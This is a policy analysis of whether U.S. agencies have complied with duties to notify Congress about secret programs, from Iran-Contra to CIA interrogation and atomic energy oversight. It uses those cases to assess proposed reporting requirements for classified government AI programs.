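Executive branch lawyers argue that the Constitution makes the President responsible for protecting military and diplomatic secrets, including deciding who sees them. They often cite the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which states that the President's authority over such information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". In 2009 a Justice Department official told a House committee that presidents since George Washington had claimed the power to control national security information "where necessary", according to the Law Library of Congress' *Congressional Access to National Security* (2009).

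The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998) applied this view to two bills on whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies. It called the Senate bill unconstitutional because it would have kept the President from deciding how, when and under what circumstances Congress received certain secrets. It found the House bill acceptable because it left that decision to the President. The administration also argued that Congress may not give lower-ranking employees a "right" to pass secrets to members without permission, according to *Authority of Agency Officials to Prohibit Employees From Providing Information to Congress*, by the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law.

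Other officials have gone further. The Federation of American Scientists' *OLC* describes a 2003 opinion that the President may withhold information about weapons of mass destruction from Congress. *Transparency in OLC Statutory Interpretation* recounts that in 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey objected to a bill on reporting secret legal opinions because it would dictate the "content, timing, and recipients" of classified disclosures. In *A New Era of Openness?*, Clark (2010) found that administrations of both parties, Bush's and Obama's, opposed telling the full intelligence committees about every covert action.

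Mukasey's objection would defeat nearly all the AI reporting proposals, because a reporting law normally specifies what an agency must report, when and to whom. The objection would also cast doubt on duties that agencies have performed for decades, such as notifying the defense committees about new special access programs.

*Egan* is weaker support than its frequent use suggests. Thomas Egan, a laborer, lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, and the Court decided whether a federal employment board could review that denial. The case did not involve a dispute between the President and Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed the case's development and its use in more than 180 judicial decisions and found that people had often misunderstood it.

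The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2013) notes that the Supreme Court had never directly decided how far Congress may limit the President's control of secrets. At a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing on whistleblowers, the Intelligence Committee argued that the President's authority is "by no means exclusive", since Congress had legislated on the subject many times. The Federation of American Scientists' *OLC Opinion Notes Role for Congress in Classification* reports that even the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) accepted in 2011 that presidential authority doesn't mean Congress "entirely lacks authority to legislate" on the disclosure of secrets.

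A law that only requires regular reports to the committees would follow long-standing practice. A law that forces an agency to give a particular inspector access to a compartment would face greater legal risk, because it comes closer to the clearance decisions at issue in *Egan*. The proposals most likely to provoke a dispute would let employees of an agency or its contractors disclose classified information directly to Congress without permission.

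Congress could lower the risk by letting the President personally withhold a specific item for 90 days, provided the President gives the committee leaders written reasons and makes a new decision for each extension. This would leave the President some control over timing without letting a program manager make the decision. A president could still object in a signing statement, a written comment on a new law, and tell agencies to follow the reporting requirement only when the White House thinks it is constitutional. The statement wouldn't change the law, but the committees might have trouble getting a court to enforce the requirement and would probably have to use their control of funding instead.

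## Did agencies honor earlier duties to report secret programs?

Congress has been ordering agencies to report secret work since 1946, long before AI was an issue. Agencies have usually delivered scheduled reports on ordinary subjects, though often late. They have a much worse record with programs that Congress might have stopped, and in four well-known cases they told either nobody in Congress or only a few leaders:

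| Program | Duty | Who in Congress learned, and when | How the gap came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Iran, 1985–1986 | Notice before a covert action, or "in a timely fashion" afterward | Nobody for more than a year | A Lebanese magazine exposed the sales in November 1986 |
| Warrantless surveillance, from October 2001 | Keep both intelligence committees fully informed | A few leaders from October 2001; both full committees in May 2006 | *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005 |
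| CIA detention and interrogation, from 2002 | The same duty, or notice of a covert action | Committee leaders from September 2002; the full Senate committee in September 2006 | Newspapers reported secret prisons in 2005 and destroyed videotapes in 2007 |
| CIA plan against al-Qaeda leaders, from 2001 | Report significant activities, including anticipated ones | Nobody until June 24, 2009 | A new CIA director learned of it and told both committees |

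### Arms for Iran

In the summer of 1985, President Reagan let Israel sell American-made missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) recounts that Reagan signed no finding for the first sales. In December he signed one to cover a shipment that had already gone. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, destroyed that finding a year later and testified that he did so because it would have embarrassed the President.

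Reagan signed a later finding on January 17, 1986. Its text, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), directed the head of the CIA "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress". The arms sales to Iran went on until that fall. The law required a written finding, but this one did not reach anyone who might have objected.

The Secretaries of State and Defense had already opposed the arms sales to Iran, and the Congressional Iran-Contra committees thought the intelligence committees would probably have objected too. Poindexter and Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the operation, said they had feared leaks. But the Iranians, the Israelis and several private arms dealers already knew about the sales. The investigators concluded that the staff really feared the outrage that would follow if Congress or the Cabinet found out.

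The other half of the affair shows the risk of relying on questions from Congress. Congress had cut off money for the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels, in October 1984. White House staff then secretly raised $34 million from other countries and ran the supply effort through a private organization with its own planes and Swiss bank accounts. When newspapers reported some of this in summer 1985, congressional committees asked about it, and Poindexter's predecessor, Robert McFarlane, assured them in person and in writing that the staff was obeying the law. A year later North told the House Intelligence Committee much the same thing. He subsequently admitted that such statements were false.

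The committees followed up on press reports, but they had no records to check the answers against. The proof came from a supply plane that Nicaraguan forces shot down in October 1986, and from a memorandum that had not been shredded, which a Justice Department official found the next month. An AI program's logs would be similarly valuable if its managers couldn't delete them.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*, the investigators blamed individuals who failed to observe the law rather than the law itself. That judgment is fair for the false statements but less convincing for the failure to notify Congress, because the wording of the statute gave the President's lawyers some support.

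### How late is "timely"?

A month after the sales became public, the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement* (1986) defended the President's silence. It interpreted "in a timely fashion" as leaving him "wide discretion", including discretion to wait until disclosure could no longer threaten the operation. On that reading, a president could lawfully delay notice for as long as the hostages remained in Lebanon. The opinion admitted that the phrase's vagueness left room for dispute, and that the opinion itself had been written under urgent time pressure.

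Kurtz (1986) reported in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway* that Congress had been told of this leeway six years earlier, while writing the law, and that a president could not be penalized for failing to give timely notice.

Senators then tried to replace the vague word with a firmer requirement, such as a 48-hour deadline. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, John Bolton, then at the Justice Department, argued that the deadline was unconstitutional. In an October 1989 letter to the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, the White House (1989) instead offered an assurance that President George H. W. Bush expected to give prior notice in almost every case, and otherwise notice "within a few days". But he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

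The argument led to the first veto of an intelligence authorization bill, in 1990. Conner writes in *Intelligence Oversight* that Bush signed a nearly identical bill ten months later. The resulting law still allows late notice, as long as it comes in a "timely fashion". Bush promised notice within "a few days" and may well have kept that promise, but his successors never made it.

The House defense bill's requirement for "prompt" reports of AI incidents has the same weakness, because a program manager who wanted to wait three months could get a legal opinion that three months counts as prompt.

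### A few leaders and no staff

The rule that lets a president brief only eight members of Congress also grew out of a failure to notify. In April 1980, President Carter sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran and told the intelligence committees only afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* says most members reportedly understood the need for secrecy. But the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, saw the decision as a sign of distrust and suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody in Congress would know. Congress wrote the eight-member option into law that year for "rare" cases.

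After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration briefed small groups in Congress on two large programs that lasted for years. Under the first, the NSA collected some communications of people in the United States without warrants. Five inspectors general reviewed the program in 2009 and counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007. Only 17 took place before *The New York Times* exposed the program.

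The program was reported, which was far better than the silence over Iran, but a briefing was useful only to someone who could act on it. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without advice. He kept a sealed copy of the letter because he could do little else.

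The CIA's detention and interrogation program followed a similar course. A Senate Intelligence Committee study, whose summary was published in 2014, found that the CIA first told the committee's leaders about its harsh interrogation techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The other members learned about the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly announced the program. The committee opened its main inquiry only after the *Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

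Some of what the CIA reported was wrong. It told overseers that it had held fewer than 100 detainees, but the study counted at least 119. Committee staff could establish the larger number because they had obtained more than six million pages of the CIA's own cables and other records. The CIA accepted some of the study's criticisms but denied that it had systematically misled Congress.

Lawyers could also disagree about whether the small briefings were legal, because the eight-member option applies only to covert action. Dennis Blair, President Obama's first Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that neither program was a covert action. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, if so, neither should have had the restricted notice. It also noted that Blair's answer appeared to conflict with what Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had said about the interrogation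 program. If officials can't agree on the legal category of a program that ran for years, they will also disagree about an AI system that both collects intelligence and supports covert action. A reporting law for AI should therefore apply regardless of a program's legal category.

The CIA had also not told Congress about a plan, begun after the 2001 attacks, to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. Its new director, Leon Panetta, learned of the plan on June 23, 2009. He canceled it and informed both intelligence committees the next day. Newspapers reported that Cheney had told the agency to keep it from Congress. The CIA said the plan had never become fully operational, so some officials believed the agency had never been required to report it.

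That defense is weak because the statute covers significant *anticipated* activities, but an AI program could easily use it. An agency could spend years training and testing a model to choose targets and call the work research throughout. The Panetta case also shows that disclosure can depend heavily on who is in charge. Three earlier directors had served while the plan existed, and none had told any member of Congress about it.

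### Reports that come every year

Most reporting duties are more routine than these. Congress expected more than 4,000 reports in 2014, according to *The Washington Post*. A 2022 law requires agencies to send most unclassified reports to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online, so outsiders can increasingly see which ones have arrived. Classified reports are not posted, and there is no published government-wide figure for how many of them are late. The best evidence comes from individual audits, such as one that found two AI reports from Justice Department agencies about fifteen months overdue.

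An agency that doesn't send a report may not be breaking the law, because Congress regularly repeals old reporting requirements. The fiscal 2025 intelligence act, for example, ended reports on foreign investment risks, student loan repayment and staff departures, among others. Reports that arrive on time can also be unreliable. In December 2025, GAO found significant reliability problems in the data that agencies send the Director of National Intelligence about how long security clearances take. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed that the Director's office neither gives agencies adequate guidance nor checks the data properly. Anyone checking whether an agency is delaying an AI inspector's clearance would be relying on those figures.

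Two earlier duties resemble AI reporting. The first, dating from 2007, requires agencies to report every year on data mining, which the law defines as searching databases for patterns that predict terrorism or crime. These reports have revealed some programs. For example, the Director of National Intelligence's first report, in February 2008, described Reynard, a research project on behavior in online games and virtual worlds.

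But the definition leaves out searches that start from a particular person or phone number. The same 2008 report noted that analysts often worked this way, using tools that traced a known suspect's contacts. The NSA was then collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and searching them from suspicious numbers. On the usual reading of the law, that program fell outside the reporting requirement, and the public learned of it from Edward Snowden in 2013. An agency could therefore comply every year and still omit the program readers would most have wanted to know about. Section 705 of the Senate intelligence bill could allow a similar omission because it covers only "novel" uses of AI.

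The other duty, in force since 2018, requires the Pentagon to report by May 1 each year on civilians killed in American military operations the year before. The Pentagon has generally delivered these reports, but not always on time. The one for 2021 appeared in late September 2022, almost five months late. The reported totals have also been lower than outside estimates. For 2020 the Pentagon reported 23 civilian deaths, while Airwars, a group that collects local reports of strikes, estimated at least 102.

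Airwars may have been wrong about some incidents, and the Pentagon had classified video and intelligence that outsiders lacked, but the gap gave Congress and reporters something specific to ask about. In November 2021, the *Times* reported that a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, had killed dozens of people and that the military had not publicly acknowledged it. No group like Airwars tracks the errors of a classified model, and witnesses to a strike can't tell which software picked the target.

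The casualty reports also show the advantage of a statute. In 2016 President Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly figures on strikes outside war zones. President Trump revoked that order in March 2019. The Pentagon's report continued because Congress had written it into law, though it doesn't cover CIA strikes.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

People who think Congress can oversee secret technology often cite the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine senators and nine representatives supervised the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the bombs, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress later reused that wording for the intelligence committees. From 1954, the Defense Department had a similar duty to report on its own nuclear work.

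The intelligence committees have the same phrase and worse luck with it, so the wording can't explain the difference. Several other things probably do:

- One committee covered the whole subject, both civilian and military, so an agency could not hide a program in the gap between two committees.
- It could write legislation itself, which no other joint committee could do, and over time it gained the power to authorize the commission's entire budget.
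- Members stayed for decades, and a cleared staff worked on nothing else.
- Members and staff went to look for themselves.

The visits produced the committee's most striking success. In late 1960, a group of members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with foreign pilots nearby. In one case, the only guard was an American sentry with a rifle. The military had not broken a reporting rule. It considered the arrangement adequate, and a written report would probably have said so. The committee's warning to President Kennedy contributed to a 1962 order to fit the weapons in Europe with electronic locks. This is perhaps the best precedent for sending technically trained inspectors to see a classified AI system in use.

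The committee could also punish an uncooperative official. Lewis Strauss, who led the commission in the 1950s, quarreled with Senator Clinton Anderson, a leading committee member who accused him of withholding information. When President Eisenhower nominated Strauss for Secretary of Commerce in 1959, Anderson led the opposition and the Senate rejected him 49 to 46. The dispute also shows that the committee did not always feel fully informed.

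In the late 1940s, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a right to know how many bombs were in the American stockpile, but for a time they chose not to ask because the number seemed too dangerous to know. Overseers of AI programs may also prefer not to know about a compartment whose secrets they could be blamed for leaking.

Critics objected mainly to how the committee used what it knew. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in their 1963 book *Government of the Atom* that the committee had taken over functions of the executive branch and become a partner in the program it was supposed to supervise. It pushed for more bombs, more reactors and a nuclear navy, often harder than the President did. By the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power thought the committee promoted the technology and paid too little attention to reactor safety. Congress stripped the committee of its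 powers in early 1977 and abolished it later that year.

The commission may have been frank with the committee partly because it expected help. If Congress created a joint committee on AI, as Deeks suggests, agencies might be just as frank with its enthusiasts but much less so with its skeptics. Giving the skeptics their own staff with equal access would help more than relying on a balanced membership.

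### No notice, no money

A duty to notify Congress is harder to forget when it is tied to a budget decision. The Senate Intelligence Committee applied this idea to covert action in 1989. *Covert Action Notification* (Rostow 1989), a White House memorandum, records that the committee had adopted a ban on using the CIA's contingency fund for any covert action without prior notice. That fund matters because it lets the CIA start an operation without first asking Congress for money.

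The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Statutory Provision Requiring Prior Congressional Notification* (1989), signed by William Barr, called the proposed funding ban unconstitutional. Barr argued that Congress could not use money to make the President surrender a constitutional power. He compared the ban to funding the Army on condition that a congressional committee get tactical control of the troops. He also argued that notice after an operation had begun would serve any legitimate purpose.

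The comparison is exaggerated, because a committee that learns of an operation does not command it, and the President could go ahead over its objections. Barr had a better point about emergencies, since the ban made no exception for cases where lives depended on acting within hours. A funding limit with a short emergency exception would meet most of that objection.

A 2022 law, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, closes a gap that the Iran-Contra affair exposed. It covers secret programs anywhere in government that other reporting laws miss, including any set up at the President's direction. The office in charge must notify the four party leaders of the House and Senate at least 30 days before starting a program, and it may not spend any money on the program until it has briefed them. The law would probably cover a program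 run by White House staff, but it might still have missed North's operation, which used private companies and foreign donations to avoid needing money from Congress.

Congress placed a similar limit on the intelligence agencies in 2024. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) describes a proposal to withhold one year's funding from any controlled access program until Congress had been notified of it. According to the U.S. Code, the version that became law on December 23, 2024 is permanent and also covers compartments and subcompartments within a program, but it applies only to those created since that date.

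The same law requires notice before an agency moves a "capability" out of a controlled access program, with exceptions for an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganization. That stops an agency from moving a tool where its overseers won't look. No similar rule applies when an agency adds a new tool to a program. If the CIA added a targeting model to a compartment created in 2019, neither the funding limit nor the transfer rule would require notice. Congress could fix this by treating the addition of a high-risk AI system as the creation of a new subcompartment.

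No public evidence yet shows whether the 2024 limit has worked. One advantage it has over "timely" notice is that a finance officer who pays for an unreported compartment personally breaks the law, and so has a reason to ask for the paperwork.

### The 2026 complaint

The latest complaint about notice is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's August 2026 report, which says the committee "has historically not received timely notice" when agency heads declassify information about intelligence sources, methods or activities. Members may then learn from the news that something they had kept secret for years has been declassified. Adam Schiff made a related complaint about secret programs when he was a House member. The Federation of American Scientists' *House Bill Would Open Up Intelligence Oversight* quotes him as saying that members "should not have to rely on the morning paper".

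Since 2013, an official who authorizes the release of classified intelligence to the press or the public has had to tell the intelligence committees "on a timely basis". The U.S. Code exempts releases made under the public records law, in court cases or after a formal declassification review. An agency that gave no notice may therefore have broken the law, used an exemption or interpreted "timely" to allow a delay. The committee gave no examples or numbers that would help outsiders decide which.

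The committee now wants written notice "immediately", with a copy of the released information. Its report, which is not law, directs agencies to do this, and the bill itself has a section requiring notice. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contained a section with the same title a year earlier.

In the same report, five Republican senators, including the chairman, wrote that during the war in Gaza the Secretary of Defense told Congress about pauses in weapons shipments to Israel, but the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, did not notify Congress of any adjustments to intelligence support. The law specifically required notice of changes in military assistance but not in intelligence sharing, and the senators proposed requiring notice of intelligence-sharing changes too. Their account is partisan and does not establish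 what adjustments Haines made, if any. But it fits the idea that officials report what a statute specifically requires and feel free not to report the rest.

The committee also noted some successes. It thanked the agencies for keeping it "fully and currently informed" about Russian and Chinese nuclear developments, and praised the defense committees for supporting one-time access to certain military space programs. Neither subject was likely to embarrass the agencies, and they had good reason to want Congress to hear about foreign weapons.

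### Which features went with compliance?

| Duty | Fixed deadline | Named official | Money withheld | Second source | Committee interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran arms sales | No | Yes | No | Foreign press, after a year | High once exposed | No notice |
| Surveillance after 2001 | No | Yes | No | Press, after four years | Confined to a few leaders | Partial notice |
| CIA interrogation | No | Yes | No | Press, later CIA cables | High after 2007 | Partial notice, some of it wrong |
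| CIA plan ended in 2009 | No | Yes | No | None | High once disclosed | No notice for almost eight years, until a new director reported it |
| Data mining | Yearly | Yes | No | Little until 2013 | Low | Reports delivered, with a narrow scope |
| Civilian casualties | May 1 | Yes | No | Airwars and the press | High | Reports delivered, some late, with disputed totals |
| Atomic energy | No | Yes | Through yearly budgets | Committee's own staff and visits | Very high | Mostly well informed |
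| New intelligence compartments | Before creation | Yes | Yes | Yearly lists | Not public | Not public |

Both routine cases, in which the agencies delivered their reports, had a fixed deadline, and none of the four worst cases did. This partly reflects the subject of the reports, because Congress sets dates for reports that it expects to be routine, and an agency has little reason to hide a study of online games. A deadline of May 1 would not have made Poindexter tell Congress about the missiles, but it would have made his silence an undeniable violation, and his lawyers could not have defended it as "timely".

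All eight laws named a responsible official, so comparing them doesn't show whether naming one made a difference. It still seems worth doing, because otherwise it is impossible to say who failed to report, but it can't be relied on to produce a report by itself.

There is little evidence that withholding money makes agencies report secret programs. Only the atomic energy case has a long record, and there the budget power was combined with an expert staff, a single committee and unusually eager members. The contra operation shows the limits of this approach, because officials who lost their funding found other money. An intelligence agency would have more trouble finding other money for a large AI model, which requires expensive computers, electricity and payments to a supplier, unless the supplier offered a free trial.

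Sources other than the agencies' own reports did the most to expose failures. The press revealed three of the four secret programs. Congress learned of the fourth, the CIA plan against al-Qaeda leaders, only because a new director chose to report it. Outside sources seldom prevented a failure. Reporters usually found out years late, and committees that questioned officials without having documents got false answers about the contras. Records exposed the problems in the interrogation study, and a visit exposed those at the NATO bases. These cases favor giving overseers a right to logs and on-site inspection as well as notice.

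Committee interest helped only when members also had staff and access. Rockefeller was interested in 2003 and could do nothing except write a letter.

### The cases nobody knows about

These cases can't establish how often agencies comply. They include only failures that somebody exposed, so those that stayed secret are missing. Proper notices are also missing, because a committee that receives one has no reason to announce it. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether presidents had generally reserved eight-member notices for the sensitive cases Congress intended, or whether they had given the required reasons for limiting notice.

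Suppose agencies were required to send Congress 1,000 notices over several decades and failed to send 20 of them, a failure rate of 2 percent. If reporters exposed five of the failures and three of the 980 successes appeared in a public report, outsiders would know of eight cases and see a failure rate of 63 percent. They could see the same eight cases if the agencies had failed 400 times and were good at hiding it.

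An auditor with access could measure how often agencies complied with at least one reporting duty. For every compartment created since December 23, 2024, the agency should have notified Congress before it first spent money. An inspector general could draw fifty compartments at random from the agencies' payment records, rather than from the lists they send to Congress, and check whether notification came before spending. The inspector could publish the resulting percentage without naming a program, and it would be the first such figure that didn't depend on leaks.
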